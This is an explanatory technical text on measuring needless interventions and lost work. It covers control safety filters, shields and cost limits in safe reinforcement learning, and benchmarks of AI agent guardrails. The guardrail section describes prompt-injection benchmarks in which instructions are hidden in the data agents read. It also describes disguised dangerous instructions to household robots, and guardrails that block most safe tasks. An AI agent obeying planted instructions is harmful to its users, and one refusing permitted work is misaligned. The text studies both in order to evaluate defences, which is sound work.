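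Let c_k be the difference between the proposed and the applied command at time step k. If all inputs have equal weight, the measures are

number of corrections = the number of steps where ‖c_k‖ / ‖u_k‖ is at least a chosen tolerance,

total size of corrections = √(Σ ‖c_k‖²),

largest correction = max ‖c_k‖,

rate of change of the commands = √(Σ ‖(u_k − u_(k−1)) / δt‖²),

where u_k is the applied command and δt the length of a time step. Chattering raises the last of these sharply. The total size is a root of summed squares, so one correction of size 1 counts the same as four corrections of size 0.5. It also grows with the length of the run, so it is only useful for comparing runs of similar length.

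Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested *predictive safety filters*, which use a model to check whether a safe path would still exist after the proposed command. If not, the filter finds the smallest change that restores one. The standard version minimises only the next correction. Their version predicts what the controller will propose over several steps and minimises a weighted sum of the corrections. They also tested a one-step filter that also penalises rapid changes in the command.

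In the experiment, a small drone's task was to swing 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter kept it within 0.75 metres, so some corrections were unavoidable. The table gives averages over five flights per filter, with a tolerance of 10% for counting a correction.

| Measure | One step | One step with penalty | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, out of 497 time steps | 76 | 299 | 194 |
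| Total size of corrections (m) | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Rate of change of commands (m/s) | 30.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 |

The one-step filter made the fewest corrections, so it would rank best on that count alone, but it did worst on every other measure. A filter that looked ten steps ahead made two and a half times as many corrections but reduced the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

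Like the share of overruled choices, these measures count necessary and needless corrections together. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated the two in another simulation, where a cart followed a fast but entirely safe path, so any correction was needless. The one-step and multi-step filters did not change the path, while the filter with the penalty changed it considerably.

### The states where a filter does nothing

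Engineers can also compare filters by the states in which they act, without counting corrections in a run. One way is to compare the set of states that a filter can certify as safe with the maximal safe set. If the certified set is too small, the filter keeps the machine out of states where it could operate safely. But a filter with a large certified set may still override many commands inside it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares *filter-inactive sets*, the sets of states in which each filter leaves the nominal command unchanged. A filter's inactive set depends on the nominal controller, unlike the set of policies that a shield allows.

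Kim and colleagues examine three filters that rely on a known backup manoeuvre, such as pulling into an empty lane. *Model predictive shielding* checks whether the machine could follow the nominal controller for one update interval, then switch to the backup and remain safe. If not, it starts the backup at once. *Gatekeeper* performs the same check for many possible switching times and accepts the nominal command if any of them would keep the machine safe. A *backup control barrier function* keeps the machine in states from which the backup would succeed if started immediately, and changes the nominal command as little as possible.

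Gatekeeper's inactive set provably contains that of model predictive shielding. If model predictive shielding accepts a command, switching after one interval is safe. Gatekeeper considers that switching time, so it accepts the command too. The result for the backup control barrier function is weaker. Gatekeeper's inactive set contains the interior of that filter's inactive set but may not contain all of its boundary.

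In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly swept through it. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In another, a car drove along a clear highway lane while an obstacle moved in the adjacent lane. Kim and colleagues ran five trials of each scenario with different starting conditions.

| Filter | Hallway: nominal controller in charge | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: nominal controller in charge | Highway: goal reached |
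|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | yes |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | yes |

In the hallway, two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper let the robot leave after the first pass because a later switch to the backup would still be safe. On the highway, the same two filters made the car change lanes needlessly, but it still reached its goal. The car therefore only took a detour at an intervention rate of 30 to 40%, while the robot in the hallway failed completely at a rate of 45%.

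The theorem also does not guarantee that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole run. It compares the filters in the same state, but once they make different decisions, the machine will be in different states. Kim and colleagues also warn that gatekeeper loses its advantage and behaves almost like model predictive shielding if the search horizon is too short or the switching times are too widely spaced.

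### Estimating how many interventions were needless

Researchers can run a simulation twice, with and without the filter, to find out whether an intervention prevented anything. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) did this with 100 test cases at an intersection without traffic lights.

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Cases with an intervention | Collisions with the filter |
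|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 0 |

The filter must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have ended in a collision. With five vehicles, that leaves 23 interventions among the 85 cases that would have ended safely, a false-block rate of 27% per run. With three vehicles, the rate is 4 out of 96, or about 4%. Some of these interventions may have been prudent responses to near misses, but none of them prevented a collision.

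Park and colleagues also derive a statistical limit on needless intervention. Their filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed command, then draws N random plans for what the vehicle might do from there. If at least one plan is safe, the filter lets the command through and stores that plan as a backup. If all N are unsafe, it overrides the command and follows the backup stored earlier. The intervention is needless if a safe plan existed but the filter did not draw it.

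More samples make this less likely. Park and colleagues show that the filter needs

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples for the following guarantee. If the filter intervenes, then with confidence of at least 1 − β, the chance that a newly sampled plan would have been safe is at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 40 × (4.605 + 1) = 224.2, so the filter needs 225 samples. In other words, in a state where more than 5% of the plans are safe, the filter has at most a 1% chance of intervening.

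The formula comes from a general theorem and is conservative here. If 5% of plans are safe, the chance that N independent samples are all unsafe is 0.95^N, which falls below 1% at 90 samples. With 225 samples, the chance is about one in 100,000.

More than 5% of the interventions may be needless even when the guarantee holds. If only one plan in a thousand is safe, that one plan is enough to make the proposed command harmless, yet the filter will usually block the command. The share of needless interventions also depends on how often the vehicle gets into such states, much as precision depends on the base rate.

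The guarantee is also relative to how the filter samples its plans, so Park and colleagues say it cannot serve as an absolute measure. They compared two sampling methods for a robot among obstacles. One spread its samples over several distinct routes, while the other concentrated them around a single route. With 757 samples each, the first method intervened at 4,672 positions on a grid and the second at 5,730. Both met the guarantee, but the robot reached its goal with the first and got stuck with the second. Using ten times as many samples tightened the statistical bound but reduced either method's interventions by less than 3%, much less than the difference between the two methods.

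### What drivers thought of two filters

When a person is the nominal controller, researchers can ask that person how the interventions felt. Oh and colleagues recruited 83 people to drive in a realistic racing simulator, 29 with a least restrictive filter, 29 with a smooth minimal-correction filter and 25 with no filter. Each person drove for five minutes unassisted, ten minutes under the assigned condition and five more minutes unassisted. All were told only that they might receive help in the ten-minute session. After each session, they rated their sense of control, the smoothness of the drive and their overall satisfaction on five-point scales.

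Both filters used the same learned value function, so they differed only in when and how they intervened. The smooth filter was active 30.3% of the time and the least restrictive filter 19.7%. The average change to the driver's input was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the least restrictive filter. These averages seem to include moments without intervention. If so, the average correction during an intervention was about 0.6 with the smooth filter and 1.5 with the least restrictive one.

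Drivers with the smooth filter reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than drivers with the least restrictive filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in accidents or lap times. Most of the smooth filter's extra interventions came before the vehicle reached the edge of the safe set, when the least restrictive filter would have let the driver's command through. The smooth filter is therefore worse by a strict count of needless interventions, even though drivers preferred it.

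Drivers in this comparison were more satisfied when corrections were smaller, but the size of the corrections may not be the reason. The smooth filter also acted earlier, took account of what the driver was doing and changed the controls less abruptly. The screen also displayed arrows proportional in length to the corrections, so drivers could see large interventions as well as feel them.

Drivers without a filter were significantly less satisfied than those with the smooth filter, even though they received no corrections. They gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but not significantly higher than the smooth-filter group. They also left the track more often, and after each accident the car restarted on the track from a standstill. Presumably many drivers were willing to accept some interference in exchange for fewer crashes.

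Smaller corrections can make the ride rougher. Oh and colleagues used a computer driver to test ten settings of the smooth filter, each requiring the car to keep a different share of its safety margin at each step. Stricter settings reduced jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration, but increased the average change to the driver's input. The human drivers tried only one setting, which required the car to keep at least 70% of its margin at each step, so their ratings do not show how satisfaction would change with a stricter or looser filter. Oh and colleagues had chosen that setting after trying the simulator themselves.

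## What does safe reinforcement learning report, and what does its cost limit settle?

Safe reinforcement learning often has no separate filter, so researchers cannot count a filter's corrections. The agent learns to keep its unsafe behaviour within a limit, and any needless caution becomes part of its policy. Researchers therefore report how well the trained agent performs its task and how much unsafe behaviour it shows.

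### The limit sets a price

The usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, an MDP in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot is in a hazard area and 0 otherwise. The total reward of an episode is called the *return*. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost per episode, the problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

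where d is the cost limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the standard solution with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets it. This is the *Lagrangian method*, and the fine is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. Training repeats three steps:

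1. The agent runs some episodes with its present policy, and the program averages their cost.
2. The program raises λ if the average is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below, but never to less than zero.
3. The agent changes its policy to increase its reward minus λ times its cost.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library, gives the rule for the second step as

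new λ = max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0),

where η determines how fast λ changes. If the limit is 25, the average cost 50 and η 0.01, λ rises by 0.25.

Suppose a robot can choose between a fast policy, with a return of 100 and a cost of 40, and a slow one, with a return of 60 and a cost of 10. The limit is 25. The best it can do is to use each policy in half of its episodes, which costs 25 on average and returns 80. If the limit rises to 26, the robot can use the fast policy in 16 episodes out of 30 instead of 15, and its return rises to 81.33. One extra unit of permitted cost is therefore worth

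(100 − 60) / (40 − 10) = 1.33 units of return.

This is also the value of λ at which the Lagrangian method should settle. With a fine of 1.33 per unit of cost, both policies earn 46.67 after the fine, so the agent has no preference. If the fine is lower, the agent chooses the fast policy, the cost exceeds the limit and λ rises; if it is higher, the agent chooses the slow policy and λ falls. In practice λ often oscillates because it reacts only after the cost has changed. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the oscillations and frequent safety violations in existing Lagrangian methods to this lag and to sensitivity to settings.

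Anyone who chooses a limit thus also chooses, usually without stating it, how much return to give up to avoid one unit of cost. A designer who would give up 2 units of return should have the robot always use the slow policy, and one who would give up only 1 unit should allow the fast policy. This rate, the multiplier, resembles the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false block, but it depends on the task as well as on the limit. If the fast policy had a cost of only 20, a limit of 25 would make the multiplier zero. OpenAI considers it an advantage that designers can pick an outcome and leave the trade-off to the algorithm, but this helps only if they know which outcome is acceptable.

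When an agent has many policies to choose from, each further increase in the cost limit tends to add less return, because the agent takes the most rewarding risks first. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the common learning algorithm PPO. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

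### Where the limit of 25 comes from

In the Safety Gym suite, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space. In the first experiments with the suite, each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so up to 2.5% of an agent's steps could be unsafe. The experimenters gave no reason for this limit. The suite has no built-in limit because its designers thought users should choose their own.

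A limit of 25 became a convention anyway. *Safety-Gymnasium*, the suite's successor, compares algorithms at that limit, and the code example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* uses it too. *SGPC* (2026) uses 25 by default for all eight of its tasks, though it also tests 15 and 5. Tomilin and colleagues apply it to every task in their suite, again without giving a reason. Their episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps, so the limit permits an average cost of 0.125 per step in the shortest tasks and 0.0125 in the longest. Some of their tasks add a fixed cost for each violation, while others add more the deeper the robot goes into a hazard. The same limit can therefore be strict in one task and have no effect in another. In two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, PPO stays below it without any constraint.

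A limit of zero has a clear meaning. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero rules out every violation with a nonzero probability, as the classical shield does. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for all the existing algorithms in its comparison and reports a safety probability next to the return. But *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods did much worse with a limit of zero than with a limit of 25, because training became unstable and they never reached a reasonable return. One possible cause is the update rule. With d = 0, J_C − d can't be negative, so λ can never fall, and any increase caused by accidents early in training is permanent.

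### What the return tables show

Safe reinforcement learning suites mainly report the return and cost of the finished policy. The table gives Tomilin and colleagues' results for five tasks at the easiest level, with the cost in brackets. A simple round robot visits goals among hazards (Point Goal), circles inside a boundary (Point Circle) or pushes a block to a goal (Point Push). An arm reaches for a target (Reacher Reach), and a humanoid runs under a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity). The last column shows whichever of seven safe-learning methods earned the highest return at a cost below 25.

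| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | Best method below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 34.3 (24.9) |
| Point Circle | 127.0 (45.0) | 89.9 (25.3) | 114.5 (24.7) |
| Point Push | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 64.3 (24.4) |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 176.6 (6.2) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,443 (12.0) |

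PPO-Lagrangian's return is 6% lower than that of unconstrained training in Point Goal and 59% lower in Point Push. In one recorded Point Goal episode, the unconstrained agent went straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with a different constrained method went around most of them and reached 31. On the older suite's speed-limit tasks, *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45%.

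Small differences in such tables mean little. Each entry is an average of ten training runs, but the 95% confidence interval is still about 5% either way in Point Goal and 30% in Point Push. The cost limit nevertheless turns small differences into a pass or a fail, even though nobody has justified its value. A method called FOCOPS earned 37.2 in Point Goal, more than the unconstrained agent, but its cost of 25.1 keeps it out of the last column.

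The final figures also leave out accidents during training. Tomilin and colleagues measure these separately as

cumulative violation = average over training of max(J_C − d, 0) / d.

In Humanoid Velocity, the P3O method finished with a cost of 19.3, below the limit, but during training it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise found that TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, repeatedly broke the constraint, especially early in training. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but for a robot that learns among people they may matter more than the final score. Preventing them is the main reason to shield a learner.

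### Learning behind a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) found that a shield raised the learner's return in the arcade game Pac-Man, even though it takes options away. The player earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. Collecting every dot adds 500 points, and getting caught by a ghost subtracts 500. Either event ends the game. Their delta-shield, which compares each move with the safest one available, looked ten steps ahead. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

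| Maze size and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a simulated warehouse where a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other units, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the average score from −186 to 420 and the success rate from 16% to 71%.

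Much of this gain comes from how the game scores an accident. In the smallest maze, the higher win rate accounts for about 800 of the 895 extra points, because winning instead of being captured adds 1,000 points. In the largest maze, the player never won, with or without the shield, so the extra 469 points must come from surviving longer and collecting more dots. In the Point Goal task, by contrast, a robot can drive through a hazard without losing any return, so avoiding hazards tends to lower its return. Whether safety raises or lowers the return thus depends partly on whether accidents already reduce it. The Pac-Man scores also come from the training phase, when an unshielded learner makes most of its mistakes, and Jansen and colleagues did not include a Lagrangian learner.

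They also proposed *iterative weakening* for shields that hinder an agent. If the agent stops making progress on its task, the shield lowers its strictness δ slightly and permits more actions. Once the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its former value. Suppose the safest action carries a 1% risk and the action needed for progress carries a 3% risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks the riskier action because 0.5 × 3% is 1.5%, which is more than 1%. With δ = 0.3, the shield allows that action because 0.3 × 3% is 0.9%, which is less than 1%.

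The rule relaxes the shield only where strictness seems to be hurting the task, and it needs no new computation. But an agent may be stuck because every way forward is dangerous, and then the rule loosens the shield when doing so is most dangerous. The total risk would also grow with the number of times the agent gets stuck. Jansen and colleagues used iterative weakening in their experiments but did not test the shield without it, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

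In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) have the shield also block safe actions that the designer knows cannot be part of an optimal solution. They report that this made learning more efficient in three test environments. They describe the shield as minimally interfering, which seems wrong in Alshiekh and colleagues' sense of the term, since it overrules safe actions. Their result is still a useful counterexample to measuring task cost by counting blocked safe actions, because blocking more of them can speed up learning.

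*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* comes closest to a direct comparison between a safety filter and Lagrangian methods. Its planner turns the agent's choices into paths around the hazards, much as a filter would. On Safety Gym tasks, this method achieved much higher return than the Lagrangian learners, with very little safety cost. The comparison used a cost limit of zero, where Lagrangian methods perform worst, so the margin would probably be smaller at a limit of 25.

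### Averages that hide the worst episodes

Agents with the same expected cost of 25 can behave very differently. One might incur a cost of 25 in every episode, and another 500 in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest. Both meet a limit of 25 exactly. Even the ideal mixture of the fast and slow policies exceeds that limit in half of its episodes.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows the effect in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. Without a constraint, the average cost during training was 19.9, and a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 52 or more. TRPO-Lagrangian lowered the average to 16.7, but a tenth of the episodes still had a cost of 51 or more. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), the average constraint held even though half of the sampled states violated the safety requirement. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*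 that averages also don't show how the cost accumulates. A robot that brushes against a hazard 25 times has the same cost as one that stays inside it for 25 steps. They therefore propose reporting the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes.

Other methods change the constraint. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. It would be 25 for one of the two agents with the same average cost and 500 for the other, so a limit on it would distinguish them. In the car task of *Saute RL*, a Lagrangian method with such a constraint reduced the average cost to 1.0, and at least 90% of episodes had no cost. The worst 1% still had costs of 39 or more. The task score fell from 2.91 to 2.72, a drop smaller than the normal variation in either method's scores.

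The Sauté method is stricter still. It aims to keep every episode within the cost budget and lets the agent observe how much of that budget is left. In the same task, it brought even the 99th percentile of cost down to zero, with a task score of 2.81. But when Tomilin and colleagues combined the method with PPO, it met the limit in only a quarter of their task settings. In Point Goal, it was extremely sensitive to the budget's discount parameter. At 0.95 the agent earned 36.9 at a cost of 99.8, while at 0.999 it stayed safe but earned −0.6.

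### How much of the caution was needless

A low return may mean that the task is hard to do safely or that the agent is more timid than it needs to be. To separate the two, researchers need the return of the best policy that meets the limit, R*(d). If R_free is the best return without a constraint, then

lost return = [R_free − R*(d)] + [R*(d) − J_R(π)].

The first bracket is the return an agent must give up to meet the limit, and the second is the further return it loses unnecessarily. In the example with two policies, R_free is 100 and R*(25) is 80. An agent with a return of 70 has lost 30, made up of a necessary 20 and an avoidable 10.

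An agent can lose return needlessly in two ways. One that returns 70 at a cost of 25 reaches the cost limit but gets less return than it could at that cost. One that returns 70 at a cost of 17.5 gets the best possible return at that cost but leaves 7.5 units of the limit unused, each of which could have added 1.33 to its return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) makes the second criticism of an earlier, pessimistic method, suggesting that a less cautious agent could get a higher return within the same limit. The limit doesn't settle whether the agent should be less cautious. Under the constraint, a cost of 24 is no worse than a cost of 5, but people near the robot may prefer the lower cost.

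For a small model with known probabilities, linear programming can find R*(d) exactly. For larger tasks, researchers can instead use the best return any method has achieved within the limit. In the results of Tomilin and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian lost 37.9 points relative to the unconstrained agent in Point Push, while the best safe method lost 0.2, so almost all of the loss was avoidable. In Reacher Reach, at least 76 of the 106 points lost were avoidable. In Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian was itself the best safe method, so this comparison reveals no avoidable loss, though a better method might reveal some.

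Some avoidable loss has causes other than caution. In a task where a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, the unconstrained agent stayed within the cost limit, earning a reward of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2, while PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793. No method exceeded the limit during training, so the multiplier should have stayed at zero, and the shortfall presumably comes from the learning process.

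The unconstrained agent's return is not a reliable upper bound either. In one pushing task, *Safety-Gymnasium* lists a constrained method that met the cost limit with 5.3 times the return of unconstrained PPO. Ordinary tuning can also greatly change the estimate of the best safe return. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far PPO-Lagrangian may change its policy in one update, its return in Point Push rose from 25 to 81 at practically the same cost. The new return is well above the 64.3 of the best safe method in the table, and above the 64.5 of the unconstrained agent, whose cost was nine times the limit.

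## How do benchmarks of agent guardrails measure lost work?

A policy trained with a cost limit has its caution built in, so researchers can only estimate how much that caution reduces task performance. Developers add guardrails to an agent that already works, so they can measure the effect more directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guardrail.

Researchers measure lost work in three ways. They can give the guardrail single actions with known labels and count the harmless ones it stops. They can record whole harmless runs, replay them through the guardrail and count the runs it leaves alone. Or they can let the agent work with the guardrail in place and count the tasks it finishes. The last method takes the most computing but comes closest to measuring what a user would notice.

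Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmless tasks of ten actions each and finishes 60 of them without a guardrail. With a guardrail, one harmless action is blocked in each of 20 tasks. The false-block rate is 2% per action, but 20% of tasks are interrupted. If every block ends its task, and blocks are equally likely in tasks the agent would have finished and tasks it would have failed, the agent finishes 48 tasks, a drop of 12 percentage points. If the agent always works around the block, it still finishes 60 and there is no drop. A paper could truthfully report the loss using the share of actions blocked, the share of tasks interrupted or the change in tasks finished.

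### The meanings of "utility"

Many papers use "utility" for the work an agent can still do under a guardrail, but they measure it differently. Sequeira and Iqbal define it as the share of harmless runs that the guardrail allows, which is 100% minus the false-block rate per run. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) defines it as success on harmless tasks while the guardrail is running. When a guardrail judges single actions, papers usually report a false-positive rate instead.

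Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, combine results from recorded and live runs in one table. Their guardrail removes dangerous tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses one. They compared it with others on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. For most of the other guardrails, they ran the agent once without protection and applied each guardrail to the recordings. A run counted towards utility if it was useful and the guardrail let it pass. Their own guardrail and one other had to run live because they change what the agent does next.

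Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that the replays are fair because the rival guardrails only stop an agent, so a live block would have ended the same run earlier. This is true only if the agent can't try again after a block; otherwise, a replay overstates the lost work.

The practice of scoring agents both with and without an attack comes largely from AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents handle bank payments, travel bookings, workplace chat and office work while an attacker hides instructions in the data they read. AgentDojo measures how many user tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker succeeds.

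Researchers still used AgentDojo's tasks in 2026, but not always its scores. Sequeira and Iqbal replay recorded runs from AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, run the agents live and report the attacker's success rate and how often agents complete tasks when there is no attack. Kachuee and colleagues use six other benchmarks and leave task completion under attack for future work. A guardrail can look better than it is when task completion under attack isn't measured. If it abandons the whole task whenever it finds a planted instruction, it stops every attack it detects and loses no harmless runs, but a user who wanted a summary of 50 emails, one of them malicious, would get nothing.

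The utility score of an agent without a guardrail also depends on how utility is defined. In the live AgentDojo test of Yu and colleagues, the agent without a guardrail completed 57.5% of harmless tasks. By Sequeira and Iqbal's definition, an agent without a guardrail always has a utility of 100%, because nothing blocks it.

### Replaying harmless runs

Sequeira and Iqbal's guardrail learns from an agent's past runs. Their main result comes from a rule-based version that they fitted and tested on the same runs. They did this to match two rival systems, whose policies also cover the whole task set. They also report stricter tests.

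| Runs used to fit the guardrail | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The test runs themselves | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Other runs from the same benchmarks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Runs from a separate, larger data set | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The share of blocked attacks hardly changes between the rows, but the false-block rate per run rises from about 5% to 21%. A developer who installs such a guardrail before collecting many runs of the agent should probably expect results closer to the last row. All three rows are based on only 126 harmless runs across seven agents. The shopping agent has 11 of them, so a single run changes its utility by nine percentage points.

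How users phrase their requests explains part of the drop. In the two older benchmarks, a typical user tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number comes from the file. In the larger data set, most users state at least one sensitive detail themselves. A guardrail fitted on the larger data set may treat an account number from a file as something an attacker planted.

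CaMeL, one of the rivals in the same comparison, blocks 99.3% of attacks but has a utility of only 31.0%. It separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, and Sequeira and Iqbal could not replay recorded runs through it, so they must have run it live. If the 31.0% is the share of tasks completed, the other 69.0% includes tasks that the agent would have failed even without CaMeL. Comparing the 31.0% with the 95.1% would then exaggerate how much work CaMeL loses.

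### Finished tasks in a simulated household

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both false blocks and finished tasks for the same guardrails. They gave a simulated household robot 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions, such as starting a fire, which they disguised with five kinds of attack. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's movements in one series of tests, and GPT-4o planned them in the other. Some guardrails checked the user's instruction, some checked the finished plan, and some checked each movement before the robot made it. Software compared the final state of the household objects with the intended state. Where no intended state was available, a language model judged the result.

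The table shows selected results. The fourth column gives a simple estimate, calculated by multiplying the completion rate without a guardrail by the share of tasks the guardrail did not block. The estimate assumes that a false block always ends the task and that blocks are equally likely in easy and hard tasks.

| Planner | Guardrail and what it checks | Safe tasks blocked | Estimated completion | Actual completion |
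|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | – | – | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama Guard, instruction | 2.7% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | EMBGuard, plan and image | 18.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | EMBGuard, plan | 26.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RoboSafe, each movement | 74.9% | 15.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o | none | – | – | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | AgentSpec, each movement | 3.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
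| GPT-4o | Llama Guard, plan | 21.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | EMBGuard, plan | 31.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | RoboSafe, each movement | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

Every guardrail in the table except RoboSafe has a completion rate within about two points of the estimate. Wang and colleagues also conclude that false blocks are the main source of lost work. The completion rate in this test therefore adds little information beyond the false-block rate, largely because most of the guardrails end the task when they intervene. RoboSafe can instead make the agent plan again, which may be why its completion rate is about five points above the estimate.

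The smallest differences in the table mean little. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between no guardrail and Llama Guard is eight tasks out of about 300. A version of Llama Guard that also receives the robot's camera image blocked even fewer safe tasks (1.7%), but the agent did not finish more of them.

The two kinds of error are more informative when compared. With GPT-4o as planner, Wang and colleagues rank RoboSafe as the strongest defence because it intervened in 92.8% of the attacks, but it also intervened in 91.0% of the safe tasks. A guardrail that stopped 92% of instructions at random would have done about as well. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, RoboSafe's rates were 77.5% and 74.9%. It therefore seems to stop attacks mostly by blocking nearly everything, and much less by distinguishing dangerous instructions from safe ones. Llama Guard, which checks only the instruction, stopped 60.0%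 of the attacks against GPT-4o and 2.7% of the safe tasks.

Adding the camera image to a guardrail's input had much the same effect as raising the threshold. When Llama Guard checked GPT-4o's plans, adding the image lowered false blocks from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised the share of attacks in which Llama Guard never intervened from 44.4% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, biases the guardrail towards a "safe" verdict.

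### Losses within the margin of error

MAS-Guard is a set of guardrails for single agents and for teams of agents that exchange messages. Kachuee and colleagues tested it with three language models as the agents and reported a 95% margin of error for each result. The table shows their figures for GPT-5.6-Terra, overall and on two of the six benchmarks. Teams of agents solve programming and mathematics problems in ACIArena, and they query a database and send notifications in OmniLeak.

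| Guardrail | Successful attacks, overall | Utility, overall | Utility, ACIArena | Utility, OmniLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% ± 2.1 | 80.8% ± 8.8 | 65.2% ± 4.3 |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% ± 2.1 | 81.8% ± 8.7 | 61.6% ± 4.3 |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% ± 2.1 | 79.8% ± 8.9 | 62.0% ± 4.3 |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 40.5% ± 2.1 | 81.8% ± 8.7 | 40.4% ± 4.4 |

With MAS-Guard, the agent's overall utility is 1.6 points lower than without a guardrail, which is within the margin of error. ToolSafe's loss of 9.5 points is well outside that margin, and a large part of it comes from OmniLeak. ToolSafe appears not to reduce utility in ACIArena, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the loss.

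Kachuee and colleagues consider a guardrail's utility acceptable if it is no lower than the bottom of the unguarded agent's confidence interval, here 47.9%. This makes the test easier to pass when there are fewer cases. ACIArena has only 99 harmless cases, so a guardrail could lower utility by 8.8 points there and still pass. A difference within the margin of error also doesn't prove that the guardrail leaves utility unchanged. Treating the runs with and without MAS-Guard as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference, so the true loss could be as high as 4.6 points. With the other two language models, utility fell by 0.5 and 0.6 points. Utility therefore fell with all three models, though none of the losses is distinguishable from zero by itself.

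Utility has several meanings even within this table. For some benchmarks, it is the share of tasks agents complete. For another, it is the share of questions they answer correctly, and for two more, it is the average fraction of required tools they use successfully. An agent that successfully uses three of four required tools would score 75% on the last measure, even if the user received nothing useful.

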